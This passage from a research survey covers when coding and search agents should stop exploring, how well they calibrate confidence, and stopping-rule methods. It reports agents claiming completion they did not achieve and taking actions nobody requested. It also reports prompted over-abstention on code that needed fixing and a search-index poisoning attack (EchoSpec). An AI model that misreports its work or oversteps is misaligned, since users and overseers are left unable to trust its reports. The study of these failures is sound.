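Checking for the bug was therefore enough only if the prompt also made clear that finding nothing was acceptable. More thinking had no clear effect.

The best of these prompts had a serious cost. On 150 other versions of the tasks, an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug, so the agent still needed to edit the code. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left it alone in 77.3% of cases with the bug report alone and in 93.6% with the last prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.7% to 81.3%. Both models abstained at least as often on the broken code as on the fixed code, so the prompt appears to have made them more reluctant to edit without making them better at telling the two apart. (The broken versions came from tasks that a weaker model had failed, so they may have been harder to judge.)

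### The case for persistence

With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.3, an agent that says "it is not here" after five failed searches will be wrong about one time in seven. That may be acceptable if the user can supply the value in seconds, but not if the agent is about to delete a setting because it found no code that uses it.

Stopping early often led agents to miss the right answer in *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026). The researchers added eight reworded copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia search index and left the passage with the true answer in place. The copies filled the top search results and changed 58–66% of the answers that three Qwen2.5 models and Search-R1 had previously got right. Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to 1.91.

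In a closer analysis of three agents, only 20–31% of runs reached the true passage. The runs that reached it gave the false answer 25–34% of the time, compared with 70–85% for the runs that missed it, so these agents needed to search more. A coding agent could make the same mistake when several test files copy a value and it never opens the file that sets it.

Abstaining more often would not have solved the problem, because the models were poor at telling whether an answer was missing or just hard to find. When Yang and colleagues deleted the passage containing the answer, every model they tested abstained only 5–10 percentage points more often than when the passage was there.

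Coding agents also give up too soon. Matter cites DeployBench, which tests whether agents can set up research code well enough to run an experiment from the original paper. Of 181 failures, 102 happened because the agent stopped too early, after checks that didn't cover the whole task. *Memphis* (2026) is a small case study in which agents had to find equipment such as lights and stands in a simulation. Giving up the search was also the most common failure in most classifications of the failed runs.

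The formula for empty searches assumes that nothing changes between looks, but a package server that is down now may work in ten minutes. Ten immediate retries may all hit the same outage and provide little more evidence than one, while a single retry after other work is much closer to an independent look. In the failing-tool experiment, the enforced rule lowered success when it ended the search just before the tool recovered. An agent with other work to do can finish that first, then retry, and abstain only if the source is still unavailable.

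## Finishing the task compared with knowing how likely the answer is to be right

The stopping rules above all depend on the agent's own estimates, such as the probability *q* that its current answer is right. An agent with a bad estimate stops at the wrong time even if it applies the rule perfectly. Suppose its real chance of being right about the timeout is 70%, but it estimates 95%. It will then value opening `settings.py` at 0.05 points instead of 0.30, and skip the file.

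Coding benchmarks mostly don't measure how well an agent can estimate its chance of being right. SWE-bench Verified runs tests on the final patch and records a pass or a fail. An agent that solves 350 of the 500 tasks gets the same score whether or not it can tell which 150 it got wrong.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move around a simulated environment, and measured separately whether they reached their goal and whether they reported reaching it. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported this and mostly kept moving. Gemini 3.1 Pro made that mistake in only four episodes.

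### Measures of calibration

As *Beyond Confidence* (2026) explains, a finite set of answers can't test calibration exactly at every confidence level, so researchers use summary measures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence. It is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. For both measures, lower is better.

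Suppose two agents each answer ten questions about a repository and get six right. Agent A states 95% confidence every time. Agent B states 80% confidence on five answers, four of which are right, and 40% on the other five, two of which are right.

Agent A's Brier score is 0.36, the average of 0.05² for each of its six right answers and 0.95² for each of its four wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Agent B's Brier score is 0.20 and its ECE is 0, because its confidence matches its success rate in both bins. Agent A gives every answer the same confidence, so a user with time to check only five can't use it to choose which ones. With Agent B, the user should check the 40% group, which contains three of its four mistakes.

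An agent can have an ECE of 0 and still give its user no way to tell which answers to check. Agent C, for example, also gets six right and states 60% confidence every time. AUROC measures how well an agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Agents A and C score 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores 0.71.

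*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) reports a case similar to agent C. One method it tested estimated an agent's chance of success on SWE-bench Verified from the probabilities that a second model assigned to the agent's final action. The method's ECE was fairly good at 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Most of its estimates were close to the agents' average success rate, so they were roughly right overall but didn't help predict whether a particular run would succeed.

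### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

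Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied longer work, with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The estimates came from a separate copy of the model that did the task. The copy could read the repository but not run code. The table compares its average estimates with the actual success rate:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
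|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reading the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After searching the patch for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Seeing the finished patch didn't help the copies predict which tasks had succeeded. Their AUROC was 0.53–0.64 before the task and 0.51–0.58 after they saw the patch, a difference that could be due to chance. In one task, on the web browser qutebrowser, the copy first estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix needed an exact setting name that might be hard to find. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a patch that looked plausible but had failed.

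The confidence estimates fell about as much during runs that succeeded as during runs that failed. A harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

By contrast, Barkan and colleagues found that all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents could make up to 70 tool calls and, after each one, estimated their chance of success. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster in runs that went on to succeed than in runs that went on to fail, so their AUROC improved at first, then fell below its starting point. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at predicting the outcome.

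The two studies may disagree because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and told it to consider signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't assume that confidence generally rises or falls during a run.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Four models stated their confidence after attempting SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the AUROC was 0.70–0.83, well above chance. The expected calibration error (ECE), however, ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper describes a single-call pipeline for these tasks, so the result may not apply to an agent that has explored for 50 steps.

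Calibration error also depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. King and colleagues had models read finished runs and estimate the chance of success. The expected calibration error was 0.18–0.20 on SWE-bench Verified, where the agents had solved 73% of the tasks, and 0.41–0.58 on two benchmarks where they had solved 39% and 49%. A model that estimated 90% for every run would be off by 17 points at a success rate of 73% and by 51 points at 39%. So good calibration on an easy benchmark may show only that the tasks were easy enough to justify the model's usual confidence.

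Some remedies lower all the estimates without making them more informative. When Kaddour and colleagues told the copies to look for bugs, GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good patches as for bad ones. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for bad patches, which would be an improvement, but the difference could be due to chance.

King and colleagues' method splits "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, has a model estimate the probability of each, and multiplies the results. With one estimator, this halved the ECE on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.18 to 0.09, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57. Multiplication probably explains part of this because it lowers the estimates, with five claims at 95% each giving only 77%.

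### Claims of completion

Outside experiments, users rarely see a percentage. They see a final report, which usually says that the work is done.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents chains of 5 to 15 large requests on the same codebase. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed a whole chain in only 18.5% of its attempts. When agents failed, they often quit early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. Each request built on the code left by the previous one, so an unreported failure could affect later work.

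Coding agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built other agents, the records didn't support nine of the final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program worked on both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure.

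Real sessions have the same problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues examined 435 reports from developers' conversations with agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69% had overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed missing database tables, but its new code discarded every command for creating them because each command began with a comment.

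Asking an agent to check again doesn't always help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to check, item by item, that a feature was complete. The agent answered that all ten items were in place and the feature worked. In the next message, the developer reported an error from a missing database column.

### Searching can raise confidence more than accuracy

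OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025), a benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, provided early evidence that searching can make confidence less reliable. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues write in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) that calibration errors on search benchmarks have consistently been larger for agents with tools than for models without them.

They then tested whether the type of tool matters, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. It answered questions without tools, with a tool it was prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with the tool. Each cell gives accuracy, then average confidence on the questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups:

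| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5%, 88% | 34.3%, 90% | 43.1%, 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7%, 86% | 22.4%, 91% | 27.4%, 97% |
| MATH-500, running code | 63.4%, 97% | 48.6%, 91% | 77.0%, 89% |

Search made the model more accurate overall, but also more confident on the questions it still got wrong. Running code made it less confident on those questions. This is probably because a search nearly always returns something that looks like support, while a program can crash or print an unexpected number. Even so, the model remained 89% confident on answers that were all wrong.

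A coding agent has both kinds of tool. Reading three more files that mention a 30-second timeout is like searching, and sending a request to measure the timeout is like running code. An agent that only reads might therefore become overconfident, though this experiment doesn't establish that because it used one small model on trivia and mathematics.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports a similar effect in larger models. With web search, GPT-5's accuracy on 783 factual questions rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.17 and its Brier score from 0.15 to 0.29. Overconfidence, which is Kale's explanation, can't fully account for this, because a model that was right 90.7% of the time and always claimed to be certain would have an ECE and a Brier score of only 0.093. Either GPT-5 was underconfident on many right answers or the figures contain an error.

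In *TimeSeek* (2026), a forecasting study, search consistently helped on questions about economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful on those about politics and technology. The paper also cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess when uncertain partly because benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified.

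Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An agent that is right with probability *q* then expects

*q* − (1 − *q*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering. This is above 0, the score for silence, exactly when *q* is above *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, which is a slip) and 90% gives 9.

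The next table applies these penalties to agents A and B, assuming that each answers only when its stated confidence is above the threshold:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | 3 | −6 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | −30 | 0 |

The agents tie when there is no penalty. As the penalty grows, B withholds its doubtful answers while A still answers everything. So announcing a penalty isn't enough to help an agent that believes it is nearly always right.

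Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, though it got only slightly better at telling which ones it could do.

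The threshold rule also leads back to the Brier score. Multiply all the scores by 1 − *t*, so that no penalty exceeds 1, and average them over every threshold from 0 to 1. An agent that states confidence *p* answers whenever *t* is below *p*, so it earns *p* − *p*²/2 for a right answer and −*p*²/2 for a wrong one. In both cases this equals

½ [*y* − (*p* − *y*)²]

which is half of the correctness score minus the squared error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a training reward of this form. An agent maximizes it by being right as often as possible and stating its true probability.

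The arithmetic proves that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but it is an inference that this scoring made today's coding agents overconfident, because companies don't publish the full details of how they reward their models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct support. It found that training with right-or-wrong rewards often makes calibration worse, though its models answered reasoning questions and were not coding agents. Xuan and colleagues' results are mixed, since reinforcement learning raised the model's confidence in wrong answers when the tool was search but lowered it when the tool ran code.

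### When searching is free as well

The same argument applies to exploration. A benchmark that scores only the final patch doesn't penalize further exploration, except through the risk that the agent runs out of budget or breaks something. Under the timeout formula, an agent has no reason to stop if exploring further carries no penalty. Its best policy is to search as long as anything might help and then guess, and it gains nothing by saying "this is enough" or "I am 60% sure".

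Some prompts explicitly require this policy. The default prompt in *BrowseConf* (2025), a study of web-browsing agents, begins its working principles with "Assume all questions can be answered." Under this prompt, the agent may not reply that it can't find an answer, and must keep calling tools until it can give a reliable one. An agent that follows these instructions can't report that a fact is missing, even when it has strong evidence that it is.

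Researchers can instead penalize exploration. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) evaluates whether each tool call is necessary, beneficial and worth the resources it uses. *SAAS* (2026) deducts points during training for unnecessary searches, but only when the final answer is fully correct, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid searching before it has learned to search well.

The lack of a penalty for searching can't fully explain how agents behave, because most runs end well before the budget runs out. The companies may already penalize long runs in training, or models may imitate the length of the successful runs they trained on. Overconfidence can also shorten searches. An agent that believes it is 99% likely to be right expects to gain almost nothing by searching further, so even a small penalty will stop it. The same agent could therefore stop too soon when searching is penalized, even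 if it searches too long when there is no penalty.

### Questions treated as work orders

A user who asks "why is the default timeout 30 seconds?" wants a reason. A coding agent might find the line in `client.py`, decide that 30 seconds is too long, change it and run the tests. The tests could all pass without the user getting an answer.

Anthropic warns developers that Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or creating backup branches in Git. It suggests instructing the agent that when a user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking out loud, it should give an assessment ("Report your findings and stop") and make a fix only when the user asks for one.

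The guide gives unattended agents nearly the opposite reminder, which is to reread their last paragraph before finishing and treat an analysis or a question there as unfinished work. That makes sense on an overnight run, when nobody is there to reply. In a conversation, it could lead the agent to edit the timeout when the user only asked about it.

Training may contribute to this habit. If most of a model's training tasks ended with a graded patch, it would have learned to respond to requests by changing the code. This is also an inference, since Anthropic's guide describes the behaviour without explaining it. A simpler explanation is that people often phrase requests as questions, so an agent asked "why is this test failing?" may reasonably treat the question as a request for a fix.

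When the agent can't tell whether the user wants an answer or an edit, it should usually answer first. The user can request the edit in one more message, whereas an unwanted edit takes time to notice and undo. The choice also affects how long the agent explores. It can stop once it has enough evidence to answer a question, but before making an edit it also has to find everything the change might affect.

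### When a check can replace stated confidence

One objection is that a coding agent doesn't need to know how likely its answer is to be right, because it can check. If the user has supplied a reliable test for the bug, the agent should run it and report the result. Similarly, it should compile a program rather than estimate the chance that it compiles.

The reply holds only if the check is good, and agents often write their own checks. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build features in stages and graded each stage with hidden tests. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests passed only 52.7% of the time. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. Among runs at the same stage of the same task, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% when the agent's own tests failed. The agent's tests therefore added almost no information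 about the result. An agent that misreads the request will usually write tests with the same misreading.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a method that corrects a model's confidence using its record on similar past tasks. When the model graded its own past work, the method did worse than with no grades, because the model marked its confident mistakes as successes. The method still worked well when another model graded those tasks with 91% accuracy.

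Human review isn't a reliable check either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with a coding agent on tasks with hidden defects. They were about equally confident in the final result whether or not they had resolved the defect, although those who resolved it spent much longer on the task.

If a check is slow, the agent still has to estimate how likely its current answer is to be wrong, even when the check is perfect. It needs that estimate to decide whether to run a 20-minute test suite, for example.

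For some questions, no test can settle the matter:

- **Intent.** If "the default timeout" might include uploads, a test can measure both values but can't determine which one the user meant.
- **Causes.** If requests began failing last Tuesday and a longer timeout stops the failures, the test shows that the change works. The original cause could still be a slow server or a fault in the network.
- **Absence.** A test can show that the timeout is 30 seconds in one configuration. It can't show that no other configuration overrides it.

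In these cases, the user needs to know how sure the agent is and what it checked. For the timeout, a useful reply might be "I'm about 90% sure it's 30 seconds. I read `client.py` and `settings.py` but couldn't see the production server's settings." The percentage helps only if the agent is right about nine times in ten when it says 90%.

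## Training methods and stopping rules that tie the stop to evidence

An agent's stated confidence is often too high, but a developer can correct it before the agent acts on it. Ding and colleagues' method, Calibrate-Then-Act, applies this idea by estimating how uncertain the situation is and putting the estimate in the prompt. The agent then weighs the benefit of exploring further against the effort required. Other methods train an agent on examples of good stopping or check its evidence when it tries to finish.

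### Calibrate-Then-Act

The agent receives the task, the actions it can take, how much each action reduces its score, and probabilities for the facts it can't yet see. At each step it either explores or commits to an answer. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer scores 1 multiplied by a discount factor for each exploratory action. If each factor is 0.8, a right answer after two exploratory actions scores 0.64.

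Ding and colleagues first tried this on a variant of Weitzman's boxes, in which one of three boxes holds a prize and the agent can either check a box or finish by naming one. When Qwen3-8B had the probabilities, it followed the best policy on 94% of the puzzles if it could reason before acting and on 20% if it could not. Without the probabilities, it followed the best policy on 23%, since an agent that doesn't know the odds can match that policy only by luck.

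(The paper summarizes that policy as committing when one box's probability exceeds the discount factor, which is exact for two boxes but not for three. With probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% and a discount of 0.5, committing at once is worth 0.40 and checking the likeliest box first is worth 0.35.)

The next test used factual questions with one optional search. The model stated its confidence, and a correction fitted on other questions converted that statement into a realistic probability. This cut the expected calibration error from 0.62 to 0.03. If *q* is the chance of being right now, *r* the chance after a search and γ the discount for searching, the agent should search when

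*r*γ ≥ *q*

The model was right on about 58% of questions when it always searched. Multiplying that by the discount gives the confidence above which it should answer without searching, which is about 35% at a discount of 0.6 and 12% at 0.2. The estimates raised the average score slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

In the failing-tool experiment, Qwen3-8B still stopped only at the deadline when it was given only a stated penalty for continuing. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a stated penalty probably doesn't help much if an agent can't quantify its uncertainty.

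### A coding task with a hidden file format

The coding test, FileReading, has 2,000 synthetic tasks. The agent must write code that loads a data file and answers a question about it, such as which user has the highest score. It sees only the file's name, but to load the file correctly it needs to know the column separator, the quote mark and how many lines to skip at the top. It can test one of these features, run code with its best guess, or answer.

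A small predictor trained on earlier tasks used clues in each file name to estimate probabilities for the features of the file's format. Its top guess for a feature was right 67% of the time, which is about as good as a predictor can get here because the researchers drew the formats at random.

Suppose the three guesses are independent, so all of them are right 30% of the time, and each test carries a discount of 0.9. The agent can run code first and, if that fails, test all three features and run it again. Or it can do the three tests first. The expected scores are:

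| Price of a code run | Run code first | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as a test (discount 0.95) | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Four times as much as a test (discount 0.66) | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The better order of tests and code runs depends on the price. Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning alone always ran at least one test before its first code run, whatever the price. When the training prompts also included the predictor's estimates, the model varied the order with the price.

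| Agent | Tests per task | Code runs per task | Right answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompted, with estimates | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with estimates | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The estimates clearly improved the trained agent when the penalty for a code run was no larger than the penalty for a test. When it was two or four times as large, they made no significant difference, because testing first is then close to the right policy. A fixed rule of always running code first, using the predictor's guess, matched the trained agent at every penalty level except the highest. The trained agent's practical advantage is that a single agent handles all the penalty levels.

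With bad estimates, the score fell below the 0.259 of the agent trained without any. It was 0.251 with randomly corrupted or uniform probabilities and 0.203 with confidently wrong ones. Ding and colleagues stress that the decline is gradual.

For the timeout question, the agent could estimate *q* from past tasks. If a settings file had overridden the default in three of ten similar cases, the agent would start from *q* = 0.7, regardless of its own confidence after reading `client.py`. But a real repository has far more unknowns than three file features, and few of the available checks are certain to give the right answer.

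### CaRT's paired examples

An agent that learns only from successful runs can pick up a shortcut, such as stopping whenever the history is long. CaRT, by Liu and colleagues, removes the shortcut by training on pairs of histories that are nearly identical but call for opposite decisions. They built the pairs from simulated medical interviews:

1. After each of the patient's answers, measure how often a separate model reaches the right diagnosis.
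2. Find an answer that raises this success rate by at least 50%, and label the history up to that point "terminate".
3. Replace only the last question and answer with a pair that leaves the success rate below 30%, and label this version "continue".
4. Have GPT-4o explain each label, then train the model on the explanation and the label together.

Qwen2.5-3B trained on CaRT's paired examples stopped at better moments than the same model with no training or with ordinary training examples. The untrained model rarely stopped on its own. Ordinary training made it more likely to stop as the interview grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said. Training on the paired examples made it much more likely to stop when the decisive answer arrived. On skin diseases, which the training had not covered, the CaRT model still did better than always asking a fixed number of questions, while the two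 comparison models did worse.

The explanations smoothed the model's decisions, but on new pairs the model trained with them chose correctly only 66% of the time, compared with 85% for the model trained without them. Further reinforcement learning made the interviews longer. The method also improved accuracy and used less text on competition mathematics, where the researchers usually had to remove several steps of reasoning to create a contrast.

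Liu and colleagues did not test CaRT on code, but a pair for a coding agent could be two histories that match except that the agent has just read `settings.py` in one and the changelog in the other. Labelling them requires a success rate at every step, and Cim and colleagues' step-by-step tests came close to providing one.

### Training the boundary between searching and answering

*SAAS*, which penalizes unnecessary searches only in fully correct runs, needs a way to tell which searches were unnecessary. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search disabled and several times with it enabled. If at least two attempts succeed without search, the question doesn't need it, and every search in a correct run loses points. If only attempts with search succeed, the correct run with the fewest searches sets the standard. A correct run with *N* searches then scores

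1 − α · max(0, *N* − *N*ₘᵢₙ)

where *N*ₘᵢₙ is that smallest number and α is the penalty per extra search. Unclear cases carry no penalty.

When only the answer was rewarded, the model soon searched on nearly every question, and about half its searches came after it already had enough evidence. A fixed penalty on searches made it skip searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. *SAAS* instead trains for accuracy alone at first and adds the penalty once accuracy levels off. It also keeps updating the boundary between questions the model can answer without searching and those it can't, because the model learns facts as it trains. The share it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

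Across seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-3B reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, while the most accurate rival method reached 43.6% with 1.89. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the rival was slightly more accurate (49.8% against 48.7%) but searched more than twice as often.

The shortest correct run may have been lucky, which would be a problem for code. If one run answers "30 seconds" right after reading `client.py`, a second run that also checks `settings.py` loses points, even though the check was sensible. Averaging over repositories where `settings.py` does override the value would correct some of this, because hasty runs would fail there.

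### Matching evidence to every required claim

Developers who can't retrain a model can still add a check that runs when it stops. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 normally end a run on a signal from the model.

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) replaces the model's signal with a list of claims. For a question about where a film's director was born, the list would have one claim about who directed the film and another about that person's birthplace. After each search, a small trained verifier compares every new sentence with every claim and labels it a match, a partial match or no match. The search ends once every claim has a match. The claims come either from the benchmark's annotations or, more realistically, from a small model that sees only the question.

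The HALT stopping rule was tested on two question-answering agents, each allowed up to eight rounds of search. The 3-billion-parameter agent used all eight rounds on 78–88% of questions, so HALT could cut searches. The 7-billion-parameter agent nearly always stopped by itself, often before the evidence covered the claims, so HALT made it continue searching.

| Effect of HALT | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
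|---|---|---|---|
| 3B agent, rounds saved with annotated claims | 45% | 37% | 20% |
| 3B agent, rounds saved with generated claims | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 7B agent, accuracy gained with generated claims | 7.1 points | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |

The smaller agent's accuracy hardly changed. On the HotpotQA questions where the larger agent had stopped too soon, its accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3% when it kept searching until the annotated claims had matches. Accuracy was 31.1% when it used all eight rounds, so most of the gain came from searching longer, and the claim list was mainly useful for deciding when to end the extra search.

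Roh and Han also let the smaller agent search all of Wikipedia instead of a small pool that contained the answer. The rule then ended the search on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions. The agent answered 39% of those correctly, compared with 11% of all questions, so a full set of matches is a useful sign that an answer is right. But the rule can't detect that a fact is missing, so if a claim stays unmatched, the agent keeps searching until it gives up or runs out of rounds.

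The verifier makes mistakes too. When the researchers gave it the claims from a different question, it still found a match for all of them on 20% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 68% when it had the right claims. The rule cut running time by 14% with generated claims, but total tokens rose by about 5,000 to 8,500 per question because the verifier reads so much text.

Code would add a difficulty because a single line can't confirm every claim. For the timeout question, one line can confirm that `client.py` sets the timeout to 30 seconds, but not that nothing overrides it.

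### Evidence-carrying termination

A stricter check makes the agent submit a certificate with its answer. In the scheme of Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, each claim in the certificate names a value, the tool results that support it, and the calculation that turns those results into the value. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then checks the following:

- The certificate belongs to this task and this record of tool calls.
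- It contains every value the task requires.
- Each cited result exists, came from a successful call and concerns the right entity and date.
- Repeating the calculation gives the claimed value.

If any check fails, the agent has to continue, and the program reports why.

Liu tested the scheme on synthetic data tasks such as lookups, totals and comparisons over time. In the first test, 288 of the proposed endings contained a planted fault. An existing completion critic accepted 252 of them. A language model that read the full record accepted 56 and also failed to accept 18 of 36 sound endings. The certificate check accepted none of the faulty endings and all of the sound ones. That perfect score is partly due to the test's design, because the planted faults broke rules that the program enforces.

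The second test used live agents. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, the agents never stopped on an unsupported answer under the certificate check, compared with 40 times under the existing critic and its controller. When another 66 runs that began with complete evidence are included, 97 of 132 runs ended in a supported answer under the check, compared with 92 under the critic and controller. The check therefore prevented many unsupported answers but produced only a few more supported ones. It also used 0.9 more turns and about 4,650 more tokens per run.

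The guarantee covers only what is on the list of requirements, which somebody has to write before the run. If the list for the timeout question requires only a value and a source, `client.py` satisfies it and the agent can stop without opening `settings.py`.

### When a repair damages a correct plan

Coding agents often work in a loop where a verifier reviews a patch and a repairer changes it if the verifier objects. Both can be wrong. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe the loop with four error rates: how often the verifier accepts a wrong plan, how often it rejects a right one, how often a repair fixes a wrong plan (α) and how often it breaks a right one (β). If *b* is the probability that the current plan is right, one more repair changes it by

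(1 − *b*)α − *b*β

This is positive only while *b* is below α/(α + β), so above that threshold the agent should stop.

Take 100 patches, of which 80 are right. The verifier rejects a quarter of the right ones (20) and three quarters of the wrong ones (15). A repair fixes 40% of wrong patches and breaks 60% of right ones. If the agent repairs all 35 rejected patches, it fixes 6 and breaks 12, and the verifier then reviews them again:

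| | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right patches | 80 | 74 |
| Patches the verifier accepts | 65 | about 81 |

The verifier's approval rate rises while the work gets worse. The threshold here is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40%. A rejected patch still has a 20 in 35 (57%) chance of being right, so the agent should submit it anyway. A second, independent rejection would lower that chance to 31%, which is below the threshold, and a repair would then be worthwhile. The votes add up as evidence does in Wald's test, but the threshold depends on the repairer.

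The method, VRR-Stop, estimates the verifier's error rates from repeated votes and the repairer's from up to 300 labelled before-and-after pairs. It looks only one repair ahead. A fallback, VRR-Guard, works without error rates and keeps the earlier plan unless a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. The table gives the share of correct answers on school mathematics problems. In the stress settings, mismatched prompts made repairs unusually destructive.

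| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the second row, VRR-Stop beat five compulsory repairs by 60.6 points, but its 2.2-point lead over no repair could be due to chance. In the third row, the verifier accepted right answers only three percentage points more often than wrong ones. VRR-Stop misjudged the verifier's error rates and repaired good answers until most were wrong. Even with a verifier that discriminated well, five compulsory repairs cut accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%.

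Wu and colleagues include short Python problems, but their main comparisons are on mathematics and tool calls. The Llama result is still a reason for caution with coding agents that verify their own work, because in *FeatureArc* an agent's own tests barely predicted whether the hidden tests would pass.

### Redirecting stalled research agents

The enforced rule of five useless results can only end a stalled search, but a controller can also redirect one. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval-aware controller that can let an agent continue, stop it, or intervene. To intervene, it makes another model call to criticize the search so far and write a very different query.

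The controller, a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses from four signals:

- how many of the question's criteria the evidence covers
- what share of the latest documents are new
- how much the latest query differs from the one before
- whether the queries still resemble the original question

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, the controller reduced searches by an average of 14 across seven agents and raised accuracy by about three points. Tongyi-DR's accuracy rose the most, from 37.9% to 47.9%, while its searches fell from 77.8 to 33.6 per question. CPM-Report had been stopping too early. With the controller, it searched more (18.2 times instead of 14.4) and found many more relevant documents, but its accuracy barely changed.

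Some of the gain may come from a stronger model's help, since the controller wrote queries for agents as small as GPT-oss-20b. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the agents already ran on Sonnet 4.5 and also gained more than three points. Among BrowseComp-Plus questions where the controller ended the search, the agent found fewer relevant documents than it would have alone in 18% of cases, though it found more in 35%.

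The share of new documents was the most useful signal, but it would probably be weaker in a repository, because an agent that opens one irrelevant file after another is always seeing something new.

### Replaying stopping rules over the same drafts

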